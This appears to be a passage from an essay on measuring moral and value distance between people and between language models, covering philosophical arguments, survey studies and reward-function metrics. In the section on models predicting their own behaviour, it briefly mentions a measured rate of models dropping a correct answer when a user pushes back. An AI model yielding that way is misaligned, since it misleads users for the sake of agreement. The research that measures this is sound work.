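In *On What Matters* (2011), Derek Parfit argued that three moral theories, in what he considered their best versions, select the same principles for different reasons. The Kantian version tells everyone to follow the principles whose universal acceptance everyone could rationally will. The contractualist version, which builds on T. M. Scanlon's work, selects principles that nobody could reasonably reject. The rule-consequentialist version selects principles whose universal acceptance would make things go best. Parfit argued that everyone has sufficient reason to will the rule-consequentialist principles, that nobody could reasonably reject them, and that no other principles pass the Kantian test.

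Many philosophers dispute steps in Parfit's argument, and even if it succeeds, it covers less than the metaphor suggests. Baumann points out that it concerns *rule*-consequentialism, while the usual rival of the other theories is act-consequentialism, the view that one should judge each act by its own results. Parfit tried to reconcile act-consequentialism with the other theories in a later volume but only partly succeeded. He also regarded his Kantian principle as a form of contractualism, which makes its agreement with Scanlon's theory less surprising. He left out virtue ethics. Because he compared improved versions of the theories, his result doesn't show that actual Kantians and consequentialists would act alike.

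Baumann argues in *The Underdetermination of Moral Theories* (2025) that two theories may be different even if they give the same verdict on every act. Textbooks usually present Kantians and consequentialists as disagreeing about both which acts are right and what makes them right. Baumann thinks the first disagreement might disappear while the second remains. He compares this to a problem in the philosophy of science, where two theories can fit all the available observations but make incompatible claims about what explains them. In ethics, people's considered judgements about cases take the place of observations.

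Even if those judgements were precise and everyone agreed about every case, the cases might not settle which theory is correct. Baumann distinguishes weaker and stronger versions of this claim without defending one in particular. Parfit's argument, if sound, would show that *some* theories have a rival with the same verdicts, while the two recipes together, if they work, would show that *every* remotely plausible theory has one.

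In a more concrete example, from a debate about political leaders, a president must decide whether to torture a captured terrorist to prevent a series of attacks. Some philosophers think the president should do it but would still be doing something wrong. A consequentialist might agree that the president should do it, but think that an act one should do can't be wrong. Comparing their choices would give a perfect match, even though they disagree about whether the president has anything to feel guilty about. Someone who thinks torture is never acceptable would advise against it, and so would have a lower rate of agreement with both.

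Philosophers disagree about how much a difference in principles matters when two theories give the same verdict on every act. Dietrich and List report that Dreier sees little at stake in such cases. Portmore holds that moral theories should specify what makes acts right, so two theories can be distinct even if they never disagree about an act. In *Moral underdetermination and a new skeptical challenge*, Baumann uses this possibility to argue against moral realism, the view that there are moral facts for us to discover. If our judgements about cases can't settle which theory's explanation is true, it is unclear how we could know.

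Even with perfect data, a researcher can't infer from people's matching actions that their principles match. With ten yes-or-no answers from each person, as for Ana, Ben and Cara, many theories would fit those answers.

### Counting theories by what they prescribe

One way of defining theories nearly closes this gap. It comes from discussion of My Favourite Theory, the proposal that someone unsure which moral theory is correct should follow the one they find most probable. To apply this proposal, a person has to know whether two similar views count as one theory or two. In *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, Gustafsson (2022) restates a criterion that he and Torpman suggested in 2014. It says you should treat two theories as versions of the same theory if and only if you are certain that you will never face a situation in which they prescribe different things.

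This amounts to requiring an action distance of zero over every situation you think you might face. The requirement is strict, since even the slightest chance of facing a case where two theories conflict makes them count as different, but it is lenient in ignoring reasons entirely. The number of theories also depends on the person. Someone certain never to face a choice like Jim's could treat the two theories about killing as one, if they conflict nowhere else, but a soldier probably could not.

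Gustafsson discusses a counterexample by William MacAskill. Prioritarians think benefits matter more when they go to worse-off people, but they can disagree about how much more. Suppose a woman has 90% confidence in prioritarianism, spread equally over 30 versions, and 10% in utilitarianism. The versions might conflict some day, so the criterion treats them as 30 theories at 3% each. Utilitarianism is then her favourite theory, and she should follow it even when all 30 versions of prioritarianism recommend something else.

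Gustafsson answers that the objection must rest on one of two ideas. The first is that people should do whatever is most likely to be right, which he thinks leaves them open to sequences of choices that make them worse off by their own standards. The second is that the versions of prioritarianism obviously belong together. In that case, there must be a better way to group theories, and My Favourite Theory can use that instead.

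Action distance could provide such a grouping, because it comes in degrees. If neighbouring versions of prioritarianism agree in 98% of situations, and each agrees with utilitarianism in only 80%, the versions form a natural cluster. But across a row of 30 versions, small differences could add up until the two ends disagree in as many as 40% of situations, twice as often as either disagrees with utilitarianism. Someone would therefore still have to decide where one theory stops and another begins.

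### Judgements that people can't explain

The principles discussed so far come from philosophers, who write them down. In *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications*, Hauser, Cushman and colleagues (2007) tested whether other people can state the principles that fit their own judgements. About 5,000 people judged versions of the trolley problem on a website.

In one version, a passenger could turn a runaway trolley away from five people and onto a side track where it would kill one, and 85% found this permissible. Only 12% said the same about pushing a man off a footbridge to stop the trolley. In two more versions, the side track looped back to the main line, so turning the trolley would save the five only if something on the loop stopped it. Turning the trolley was permissible to 56% when a heavy man would stop it, and to 72% when a heavy object with a man standing in front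 of it would.

The pattern fits the *doctrine of double effect*, which holds that harming someone as a means to an end is worse than harming them as a side effect. Average answers differed little by gender, age, education or religion. But when the researchers asked people who had judged two versions differently to explain why, most could not do so adequately, even though they only had to name a factual difference between the two cases and say that their judgement rested on it.

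These results suggest that stated principles are a poor guide to how people judge. Two people could give identical answers, but one might mention using a person as a means while the other gives no reason. Comparing their stated principles would make them seem different, though they may differ mostly in how well they explain themselves.

However, different groups shared an average pattern of judgements, which can hide disagreement between individuals. Two random participants would agree 79% of the time about the footbridge (0.88² + 0.12²), but only 51% about the heavy man on the loop. The participants had also chosen to visit a website about morality, so they were not a representative sample of humanity.

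Later and related work supports parts of the finding. Awad and colleagues (2020) put three similar dilemmas to 70,000 people in 42 countries. People in every country found turning the trolley onto a side track most acceptable, then the loop, then the footbridge, although the level of acceptance varied considerably between countries. This replicates the pattern of judgements but not the failure to explain them. Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006) found that people explaining their judgements generally mentioned the difference between acting and failing to act, and between harm with and without physical contact, but tended to leave out the difference between a means and a side effect.

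Professional training may not solve the problem. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) found that the order in which philosophers read such cases substantially influenced which general principles they endorsed afterwards. Even experts seem to adjust their principles to the cases they have just judged, so their answers to a questionnaire about principles may partly depend on which cases they read first.

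### Ethicists and their dinners

People's behaviour can also differ from their stated principles. In *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors*, Schwitzgebel and Rust (2014) surveyed 198 professors of ethics, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors from other departments in the United States. They asked about eight topics, including voting, giving to charity, keeping in touch with one's mother and eating meat. For some topics they also had direct evidence of behaviour, such as voting records and replies to emails that appeared to come from students.

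The results on meat show the contrast most clearly.

| Group | Rated regularly eating the meat of mammals as morally bad | Had eaten it at their last evening meal |
|---|---|---|
| Ethicists | 60% | 37% |
| Other philosophers | 45% | 33% |
| Professors in other departments | 19% | 45% |

Ethicists and professors outside philosophy differed by 41 percentage points in what they said about meat and by 8 points in what they reported eating. The differences in eating were not statistically significant. With samples of this size, the true gap in eating between those two groups could plausibly be anywhere from slightly below zero to about 18 points, but even 18 is less than half of 41. Across all eight topics, ethicists expressed stricter views on some, but they did not behave unequivocally better than both comparison groups on any.

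The group figures in the table don't establish hypocrisy. The 60% of ethicists who disapproved of eating meat and the 37% who ate it that evening add up to less than 100%, so the two groups might not overlap at all. The two questions also differ, because a person can disapprove of eating meat regularly and still eat it occasionally. When Schwitzgebel and Rust compared attitudes with behaviour, the results were mixed. Of the three groups, ethicists showed the strongest relationship between the two for voting and the weakest for giving to charity.

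Schönegger and Wagner (2019) repeated the study with 417 professors in German-speaking countries. They again found that ethicists behaved no better than other academics on the vast majority of topics. The exception was vegetarianism, the most famous example of the original finding, where ethicists both held stricter views and reported behaving accordingly. The results on ethicists' views were mixed, and on some topics ethicists were more lenient than their colleagues.

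### Acting alike for different reasons

Many people would object to these comparisons because they don't consider acting alike for different reasons to be moral agreement. Kant described a shopkeeper who gives every customer the right change because a reputation for honesty is good for business. Another shopkeeper might do the same because he values honesty, and most of us would praise only him. We need to know their reasons to decide whom to admire, and we can't learn those by counting matching transactions.

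Reasons also matter for trust. A customer who can't count, or who will never return, would be safer with the shopkeeper who cares about honesty. And people with different reasons respond differently to new evidence. Suppose inspectors proved that a farm gave its pigs happy lives and killed them painlessly. Singer's main argument against buying its pork would lose much of its force, though he would still worry about the habits that buying it encouraged. Regan's argument from rights would be unaffected.

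Action distance can capture much of this difference in reasons if the researcher changes the situation, as with Sam's taxes. The two shopkeepers would act differently with a customer who can't count, and Singer and Regan might differ over whether to eat pork from the painless farm. Part of what people call a difference in reasons is therefore a difference in how people would act in situations that haven't come up yet.

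Two people may have identical policies today and still react differently to a moral argument. Someone who avoids meat because of animal rights might start eating it if a philosopher persuaded her that animals have no rights, while a utilitarian who also avoids meat would keep avoiding it. The first person would have learned no new fact about farms, so her policy itself would have changed.

Some evidence suggests that moral arguments can change behaviour as well as opinions. Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) assigned 1,332 students to read and discuss an article either on the ethics of eating meat or on charity. Afterwards, 43% of the meat group agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29% of the charity group. In campus restaurant receipts for 495 of the students, the share of larger purchases that included meat fell from 52% to 45% in the meat group and stayed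 at 52% in the charity group. The argument may not have been the only cause, because students could also watch a video and the researchers could not tell which part of the teaching made the difference. Still, two students who bought the same lunches before the class could have bought different ones afterwards, and their earlier receipts would not have shown which of them would change.

The usual reply is that people can live together without sharing reasons. Drivers need to stop at red lights, but it doesn't matter to anyone at the junction whether they do so out of respect for the law or fear of a fine. Sunstein's judges likewise decided cases together without sharing reasons. For this purpose, requiring agreement on reasons would create needless disputes. Coordination sometimes requires people to act differently, though. When two drivers meet at a narrow bridge, one has to wait while the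 other crosses.

This reply works best when people can foresee the situations they will share. Two flatmates renting a place for a month can ignore each other's reasons for doing the washing-up. But a couple who plan to raise a child together will face choices neither has imagined, and they will have to predict each other's decisions mostly from each other's reasons.

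## Comparing the result with distance in survey values

A couple who want to know how alike they are before having a child could each fill in a questionnaire about their values. Rating short descriptions is easier than stating a principle, and psychologists can compare the scores across thousands of people. But a couple with similar scores may still make different choices.

### From answers to a profile

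The 40-item version of Schwartz's Portrait Values Questionnaire describes a series of people, and respondents rate how similar each one is to themselves. "It is important to her to have a good time" measures hedonism, and "It is important to her never to annoy anyone" measures conformity. Borg and Bardi (2016) explain in *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?* that answers run from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me") and that researchers average the answers for each value. This gives each person a profile of ten numbers.

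*A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (Schwartz, 2021) arranges the ten values in a circle, with compatible values next to each other. Benevolence (caring about the people one often deals with) is next to universalism (caring about everyone and about nature). Both are opposite power and achievement, because concern for others can conflict with getting ahead of them. The portraits leave out context because Schwartz regards basic values as goals that people bring to every situation. A profile can therefore show that someone cares a lot about security, but not whether she would turn down a risky job.

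The Moral Foundations Questionnaire has 30 items, six for each of five foundations: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. In half of them, people rate how relevant something is to their moral judgements. In the other half, they say how far they agree with a statement, such as "It is more important to be a team player than to express oneself". According to *The Effect of Moral Congruence of Calls to Action*, researchers average the six answers for each foundation to get a score from 0 to 5. *Moral foundations theory and the narrative self* criticises the statements for being general, although the designers meant them to capture judgements in context.

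*The impact of shared sense of agency and moral dispositions* describes a revised version with 36 items that measures equality separately from proportionality, the idea that people should get what they deserve. Two people who disagree about whether to divide a bonus equally or by effort might get the same fairness score on the old version but different profiles on the new one.

Some people give high ratings to almost everything. Researchers usually correct for this by *centring*, which means subtracting a person's mean rating from each of that person's ratings. Schwartz, quoted by Borg and Bardi, justifies this on the grounds that people use the scale differently and that trade-offs between values influence behaviour. Someone who gives tradition a 5 and everything else a 6 has put tradition last, even though 5 is a high rating.

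Borg and Bardi argue that the mean can also carry information. A person who gives low ratings to all ten values may care little about any of them, while someone who rates them all highly may rely more on values in general. Centring can make these two people look the same. It can also change how strongly a value appears to be related to other traits. In a meta-analysis that Borg and Bardi cite, agreeableness correlated −0.57 with the importance of power in studies that used centred scores, but −0.25 in studies that used raw scores.

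### Correlation and Euclidean distance

Researchers often compare two profiles, a and b, with the Pearson correlation:

r = Σ (a_k − ā)(b_k − b̄) / √[Σ (a_k − ā)² × Σ (b_k − b̄)²]

Here a_k is one person's score for value k, and ā is the mean of that person's scores. The alternative is the Euclidean distance, the straight-line distance between two points:

d = √Σ (a_k − b_k)²

These measures can disagree about which people are closest. Suppose Eve, Finn and Gita, three invented people, have the following scores on four values.

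| Person | Benevolence | Self-direction | Security | Power | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eve | 6 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Finn | 3 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 2 |
| Gita | 5 | 6 | 3 | 2 | 4 |

Finn's scores are exactly half of Eve's. Gita's are the same as Eve's except that she swaps the top two values.

| Measure | Eve and Finn | Eve and Gita | Who is closer to Eve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 1.0 | 0.9 | Finn |
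| Euclidean distance, raw scores | 4.3 | 1.4 | Gita |
| Euclidean distance, centred scores | 1.6 | 1.4 | Gita |

The correlation doesn't depend on the level or spread of a person's scores, so Eve and Finn count as identical. Centring removes the difference in level, which is most of the distance between them. A small distance remains because Finn's scores are closer together than Eve's.

Which measure better predicts agreement on actions depends on the choices people face. Suppose each person has to choose between two of the four values and always acts on the one they rate higher. Eve and Finn agree on all six possible pairs of values, and Eve and Gita agree on five (83%), so the correlation ranks the two pairs of people correctly. But if the choice is between helping a neighbour and staying on the sofa, Finn may stay on the sofa while Eve and Gita both help. The raw Euclidean distance would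 then predict agreement better.

People whose survey profiles correlate highly can still disagree often. Eve's and Gita's profiles correlate at 0.9, but they would disagree most of the time if most of their choices set benevolence against self-direction. The survey doesn't measure how often those two values conflict in their lives.

### The same people measured both ways

In *Knowing But Not Doing*, researchers gave the same people and language models both the Schwartz questionnaire and a set of choices. They based the choices on 3,000 Reddit requests for advice about careers, money, education, relationships and ethics. For each request, GPT-4o and Qwen-2.5 each wrote ten possible actions, one for each of Schwartz's values. The researchers divided these 20 actions into five questions, each with four options that expressed different values, for a total of 15,000 questions.

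In one request, a mother is upset because her ex plans to take their three-year-old to play on a bouncy castle at his new partner's house. She can insist that he consult her about all such plans, propose a meeting to clarify what they had agreed, focus on the fun her son will have, or remind her ex of the family traditions they both promised to uphold. Two experts checked the options by trying to pick the one that matched a given value in each of 50 questions, and they were right 91.3% of the time on average.

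The researchers recruited 55 people born and living in the United States, and kept the 47 who passed at least three of five attention checks. Each of them completed the questionnaire and then answered about 107 of the questions. Ten language models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet, also completed the questionnaire. Nine of the models answered all 15,000 questions under five prompts, and Grok-4 answered a tenth of the questions. Each participant's choice profile is the share of questions in which they chose each value, minus the 10% expected from random choice.

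| Comparison | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Pairs of people, both measures together | −0.79 to 0.98 |
| Pairs of models, questionnaire | Above 0.85, except that Gemini averaged 0.70 with the others |
| Pairs of models, choices | 0.99 to 1.00 |
| Average person and average model, questionnaire | 0.91 |
| Average person and average model, choices | 0.99 |
| Questionnaire and choices, people | 0.41 |
| Questionnaire and choices, models | 0.32 |

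The measured differences between people are very large and those between models are very small, partly because each person answered far fewer questions. Each value was an option in about 43 of the questions that a participant answered, and the researchers calculate that their estimate of how often the person chooses it could be off by up to 15 percentage points. Most models answered thousands of questions about every value, so their estimates contain almost no random error.

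The extremes of the human range are especially weak evidence. The 47 participants form 1,081 pairs, and each profile contains only ten numbers, so about five pairs would have had correlations below −0.76 even if everyone had clicked at random. A correlation of −0.79 therefore doesn't prove that any two participants had opposite values.

The researchers don't say whether people are closer in their choices or in their questionnaire answers. A difference between the two distributions would also be hard to interpret, because the two measures contain different amounts of random error.

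Participants also answered five of the questions twice, with the options in a different order. The 47 participants chose the same option 69.4% of the time, with a margin of error of about 6 points. Noise limits agreement between two participants to about the same rate. This limit is a rough estimate because it rests on only five questions per person and some people may have remembered their first answers.

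The comparison between people and models is a real example of Pearson and Euclidean measures disagreeing. The average person and the average model ranked the values in nearly the same order, but when the researchers plotted the choice profiles, the models formed compact clusters apart from the people. The researchers attribute the separation mainly to the models' larger scores. The shares in a choice profile must add up to 100%, so larger scores must mean that a model picks its favourite values more often than people do and its least favourite ones less often. Russo and colleagues found a similar pattern on contested dilemmas, where a model's repeated answers were more uniform than a crowd's.

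The average of the participants' questionnaire profiles correlated 0.91 with the models' average and 0.79 with a previously published human average. With only ten values, a change in the order of two or three can produce a gap this large, and a group's average is a poor guide to any one person in it. The correlations therefore don't show that the participants had more in common with language models than with other humans.

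The correlations of 0.41 and 0.32 between questionnaire and choices are also based on group averages. They show that the values people rated highest were often not the ones they chose most. But they don't show whether people who care more than others about security also choose it more often. If the security options were dull advice in most questions, everyone would choose security less often than the questionnaire suggests. That would lower the correlation between the averages, even if the most security-minded people still chose it most often.

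### Matching profiles and matching choices

Two people can have identical choice profiles and never choose the same option. Suppose Eve and Gita each answer ten questions that set benevolence against security, five about family and five about money. Eve chooses benevolence in the family questions and security in the money questions, and Gita does the opposite. Each chooses benevolence five times and security five times, so their profiles are identical, but their agreement rate is zero.

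The models' correlations of 0.99 to 1.00 therefore don't mean that they chose the same option in 99% of the questions. The models may well agree very often, but finding out would require comparing their answers to each question, not just their profiles.

Because every option stood for one value, the researchers also couldn't tell when people chose the same act for different reasons. The mother who proposes a meeting with her ex might want to protect her son, keep the peace or have more say in his upbringing. The study would record the same value in all three cases. Sunstein's defenders of endangered species, who back the same law for different reasons, would likewise appear to share a value. The design can show which kinds of advice people prefer, but not whether people with different values often act alike.

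### One value, several acts

People can also share a value and act differently. Psychologists call the concrete acts and situations that a person associates with a value its *instantiations*. In *Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation* (2018), Hanel, Maio and colleagues asked 630 people, mostly students, in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom for examples of situations in which particular values mattered. The study covered 23 values, with roughly 25 to 45 people per value in each country.

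The answers varied so much that few examples were common even within one country. Only seven examples in Brazil and seven in the United Kingdom came from at least half of the people who had considered the relevant value. No example from India was that common, although many of the Indian answers were short or hard to interpret. Hanel and colleagues warn that people who discuss protecting the environment may misunderstand each other, because one is thinking of carbon emissions and another of putting rubbish in a bin.

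In a second study, students in Brazil and the United Kingdom matched about 138 examples to the values they illustrated. The Brazilians matched 94 correctly and the British 110. Both groups usually recognised examples that had come mainly from the other country, so they seemed to understand the values in much the same way even when different acts came to mind first. A few examples were large exceptions. 84% of the Brazilians matched "Living your own life and not following the crowd" to self-discipline, while 83% of the British matched it to freedom, which conflicts with self-discipline in Schwartz's circle.

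People who share a value can still hold opposed views on a specific issue. Hanel and colleagues cite earlier research in which people in Turkey valued equality as much as other Europeans did but supported gender equality less. Within Turkey, people who rated equality as more important were slightly less likely to endorse gender equality.

As one explanation, Ponizovskiy, Grigoryan and colleagues (2019) argue in *Social Construction of the Value–Behavior Relation* that a value can guide someone's behaviour only if the person believes the behaviour expresses it. Cara, who turned down the food bank, may care about benevolence as much as Ana does. The questionnaire would record that shared value but not Cara's belief that her money would do more good abroad.

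People who rate a value equally can still differ on many of the actions that serve it. Suppose two people give the environment the same top rating, so their survey distance on this value is zero, and there are eight things they could do for it. One recycles, saves water, takes the bus and turns off lights. The other takes the bus, turns off lights, insulates her house and avoids flying. Both do two of the eight things and neither does another two, so their agreement rate is only 50%.

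### Language models' stated values and their choices

*Mind the Value-Action Gap* (Shen, Clark and Mitra, 2025) puts similar questions to language models. Its test, ValueActionLens, combines 12 countries with 11 topics, such as health and religion, to make 132 scenarios. For each scenario, the researchers took 56 values from Schwartz's theory and generated two actions per value, one that expresses it and one that goes against it, which gave 7,392 pairs. A model first said how much it agreed with the value in that scenario and later chose between the two actions.

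They scored the match between statements and choices with the *F1 score*, which runs from 0 to 1. The models' choices matched their stated values in 81% to 86% of the pairs, but the F1 scores suggest that they seldom matched. The best of the seven models, GPT-4o-mini, scored 0.564, and GPT-3.5-turbo scored 0.179.

The explanation is that F1 ignores one kind of match. With "disagree" coded as 1, the formula is

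F1 = 2 × both disagree / (2 × both disagree + mismatches)

When "agree" is coded as 0, F1 leaves out the cases in which the model both endorses a value and acts on it. Suppose a model endorses and acts on the value in 80 of 100 cases, rejects it in both statement and action in 5, and is inconsistent in the other 15. Its statements and actions match in 85% of cases, but its F1 is 10/25, or 0.40. If the researcher coded "agree" as 1, the same answers would give an F1 of 160/175, or 0.91.

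Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the imbalance between "agree" and "disagree" keeps F1 low. But the plain agreement rate gives too high a score to a model that approves of nearly everything. Cohen's kappa, estimated from the published scores and mismatches, is about 0.47 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.14 for GPT-3.5-turbo, although their agreement rates are 85% and 81%. GPT-3.5-turbo usually chose the action that expressed a value even when it had said it disagreed with that value.

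Shen and colleagues also measured the distance between the two answers for each value, as the absolute difference on a graded scale. For GPT-4o-mini, most of these distances were fairly small, but they were larger for values such as "independent" and "choosing own goals". They ranked the values by distance to find the largest gaps in each scenario. This ranking is more informative than a single score because a model could be consistent about honesty but inconsistent about independence.

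Some of the mismatches may arise because people can act on the same value in different ways. In one case, a model endorsed loyalty in a religious setting but chose to criticise members of its group publicly when it disagreed with them. The other option was meant to express loyalty, but many loyal people think they should speak up when their group goes wrong. In another case, a model rejected "social power" at work but chose to delegate tasks and make sure the team met its deadlines, which a manager with no interest in power might also do. When 27 people with relevant cultural backgrounds checked a sample of the actions, they rated 88% as correct for the intended value. Errors in the actions could therefore explain some of the gap, but probably not all of it.

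*Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (Rakshit, Zhang and Shen, 2026) replaced the two options with free-form advice. Its test, VALDI, gives a model one of 4,941 requests for advice. The model rates each of Schwartz's ten values as one to encourage, treat neutrally or discourage, and separately writes a reply to the person. Another language model then classifies which values the reply encourages or discourages.

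GPT-4o's replies matched its stated values with an F1 score of 0.451, again averaged over the three labels. Random labels would score about 0.30. The researchers also calculated a distance of 0.1685 on a scale from 0 to 1. If moving from "encourage" to "neutral" counts as one step, that is a total difference of about 3.4 steps over the ten values.

Asking GPT-4o to reason in four steps before replying made the match slightly worse, lowering the score to 0.422 and raising the distance to 0.1785. In a comparison of four models on 500 requests, reasoning lowered the score for GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B but raised it for Gemini 3 Flash, from 0.477 to 0.498. GPT-4o often mentioned values such as power, achievement and stimulation in its reasoning and then left them out of its reply.

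The scoring probably overstates the gap, because Rakshit and colleagues treated a value that didn't appear in the reply as neutral. If a model's stated values include both benevolence and security, and its reply is two sentences of advice about security, the missing benevolence counts as a mismatch. But leaving a value out isn't the same as acting against it, and a reply that promoted every stated value might be poor advice. The judge also agreed less with human annotators (a kappa of about 0.62) than two humans agreed with each other (0.75 to 0.81).

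Rakshit and colleagues reduced the gap by having other models check replies against the stated values and rewrite them. After two rounds, GPT-4o's score rose from 0.451 to 0.577. The judge that guided the rewriting also scored the result, so some of the improvement may come from tailoring the replies to that judge. But in blind comparisons, people also thought the rewritten reply fitted the stated values better in 65% of the cases where they had a preference.

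### Could the gap be measurement error?

Someone who trusts questionnaires could object that a low correlation only shows that the instruments are unreliable. A measure with a lot of random error correlates poorly with anything, including another measure of the same thing.

It is reasonable to worry that individual scores are unreliable. Psychologists often measure reliability with *Cronbach's alpha*, which is higher when people's answers to items about the same value are more strongly correlated. For the 40-item questionnaire, Schwartz reports an average alpha of 0.64, ranging from 0.47 to 0.75 across the ten values. A later version averages 0.77. The Moral Foundations Questionnaire has similar reliability problems. In a Polish study, *Moral foundations of pro-choice and pro-life women*, alpha was 0.61 for care and 0.56 for fairness.

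There is a standard way to estimate how much random error lowers a correlation. If two measures would correlate perfectly without error, the highest correlation one can expect to observe is

√(reliability of the first measure × reliability of the second)

A reasonable guess for the reliability of the questionnaire in *Knowing But Not Doing* is 0.64. Correcting the 69.4% consistency on repeated questions for guessing among four options gives about 0.59. If 0.59 is used as the reliability of the choices, the highest expected correlation is √(0.64 × 0.59), or 0.61. Dividing the observed correlation of 0.41 by 0.61 gives about 0.67, which would still be well short of a perfect relationship.

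The correction is also too large, because a profile based on about 107 answers is more reliable than a single answer, and the 0.41 comes from averages over 47 people, in which random errors largely cancel out. Measurement error is therefore a poor explanation for this result. The small number of values is a better reason for caution, since each average profile has only ten. If we treat those ten as a sample of all possible values, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.3 to 0.8. For the same reason, the difference between 0.41 for people and 0.32 for models means very little.

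Random error can explain even less of the models' result. Most of them answered 15,000 questions under five prompts, and how often they chose each value varied by only 2.5% on average between prompts. Their questionnaire scores varied more, by 9.3%, but the English and Chinese versions of the questionnaire gave profiles that correlated above 0.95 for every model. The models can also usually tell which value an option expresses. Four of them were asked to pick the option that matched a named value, and they were right 88.7% of the time. But the questionnaire could be reliable and still not measure what drives behaviour, because the models may have learned a consistent way of describing themselves that has little to do with the advice they give.

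*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) tested for this more directly. Blandfort and Pawar measured 12 model configurations on nine sets of behaviours, such as how often a model drops a correct answer when the user pushes back, and asked each model to predict its own rates. They also estimated a *noise ceiling*, the correlation a perfect predictor would reach given the random error in the measured behaviour. Predictions from a general description correlated only 0.04 with behaviour. When the models saw the exact test questions, the correlation rose to 0.24, and the typical result was 27% of the ceiling.

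The two halves of the predictions were also consistent with each other, so random answers don't explain the weak result. When the researchers asked the models about "capable AI agents in general" instead of about themselves, the answers predicted the models' own behaviour about as well, with a correlation of 0.28. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that the predictions mostly reflect a general idea of how AI assistants behave. The models were predicting behaviour, not rating values, but the results show that a gap between answers and behaviour can remain after researchers allow for noise.

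The objection is stronger when it concerns the answer options. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) had 24 language models choose between two values in the abstract and then between actions in dilemmas. They ranked 16 values by each method and correlated the rankings. When Llama 3.1 405B always had to pick one of two options, the correlation was about 0.2. When it could also say that two values were equal or that it depended on the situation, and the researchers left those answers out of the ranking of stated values, the correlation rose to about 0.7.

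When the models could also give neutral answers in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them, because they seldom chose an action and their few choices gave a poor ranking. The same models can therefore look fairly consistent or quite inconsistent depending on which answers a researcher allows and then discards. Mahajan and colleagues recommend including neutral answers in the analysis.

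The most direct way to compare survey distance with action distance would be to calculate both for every pair of people. Researchers could give everyone the same questionnaire and scenarios, then check whether the pairs with the most similar survey profiles also chose the same action most often. The scenarios should include actions that people could choose for several reasons. Otherwise the researchers would again assume that two people who make the same choice share the same value.

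## Comparing the result with distance in terminal goals

A survey profile is a list of numbers, so a researcher can compare two people by subtracting one profile from the other. Subtraction is less reliable for terminal goals, which theorists write as utility functions, because it can give a large distance between two people who always choose alike and a tiny one between two people who never do.

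Suppose one person gives three outcomes the values 3, 2 and 1, and another gives them 300, 200 and 100. Their numbers differ by up to 297, but the two people would make the same choices, even between gambles. A third person gives the outcomes 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01, and a fourth gives them −0.03, −0.02 and −0.01. Their numbers differ by at most 0.06, but the fourth person's favourite outcome is the third's least favourite. In *STARC*, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) give this as a reason to standardise goals before measuring the distance between them.

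### Different numbers, same best policy

When an agent acts many times in a row, theorists usually write its goal as a *reward function*, which assigns a number to each step. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number leaves the best policy unchanged, and so does a change called *potential shaping*.

Suppose a volunteer carries a food parcel from a depot, past a corner, to a house. One reward function gives her 0 for reaching the corner and 10 for reaching the house. Another gives her 6 for the corner and 4 for the house, and takes away 6 if she walks back from the corner to the depot. Both give a total of 10 for a completed delivery, however often she turns back on the way.

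The general formula for potential shaping is

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γ × Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

The situation before action a is s, and the situation after it is s′. Φ assigns each situation a number, which is 6 for the corner and 0 for the depot and the house. The discount factor γ is the weight given to a reward that comes one step later, and it is 1 in the example. The formula adds an amount when the volunteer arrives somewhere and subtracts the same amount when she leaves, so over a long series of steps, the only part that doesn't cancel out depends on where she started, which she can't change.

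### Measuring the distance between goals with EPIC

In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) proposed a distance that ignores both changes, called Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC). They wanted to check whether a program had learned the right goal from people.

The first step removes any potential shaping by replacing each reward function R with a standard version:

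C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

S, A and S′ are a situation, an action and a next situation drawn at random, and E is the average over many draws. If shaping has raised the reward for arriving at the corner, it has also lowered the average reward for leaving the corner, so the added terms cancel it. The second step calculates the correlation ρ between the two standardised functions over a chosen set of steps, and turns it into a distance:

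D = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

The distance is 0 for a perfect correlation, about 0.71 for no correlation and 1 for exact opposites.

Gleave and colleagues explain why they didn't simply compare behaviour. Suppose a user prefers A to B and B to C, but a program has learned to prefer A to C and C to B. As long as A is available, the program will do what the user wants. If A becomes unavailable, it will choose C, the user's least favourite.

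Another test of EPIC used two goals for an agent crossing a grid of nine squares with a cliff along one edge. The two goals lead to the same route on firm ground. If the ground is slippery, an agent with one of the goals makes a detour, accepting a penalty of 1 to avoid the risk of losing 4 by falling. The action distance between the goals would be zero on firm ground, but their EPIC distance is 0.27.

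EPIC still depends on the set of steps, much as action distance depends on the situation set. Gleave and colleagues built a goal called Mirage to exploit this. It matches the true goal everywhere except near one remote spot, where it gives a larger reward than the real target does. They measured its distance from the true goal over three sets of steps in a maze:

| Steps used for the comparison | EPIC distance |
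|---|---|
| An expert's direct route to the target | 0.00005 |
| Random wandering | 0.017 |
| A mixture of the two | 0.397 |

The expert and the wanderer came near the remote spot too rarely to reveal the difference. The mixture revealed it because it often got round the wall and then strayed. An agent trained on Mirage scored −30.4 by the true standard, while one trained on the true goal scored −5.2, so the small distances measured with the expert and the wanderer were badly misleading.

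EPIC also limits how much one agent can lose if another agent with a different goal acts for it. This loss, called regret, is at most 16K × ‖R‖ × D / (1 − γ), where ‖R‖ is the overall size of the first agent's rewards and K is larger when the set of steps under-represents what the two agents would do. The limit is loose, since if every reward is 1 or −1, it exceeds the largest possible loss once D passes 0.125.

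### What STARC proves about regret

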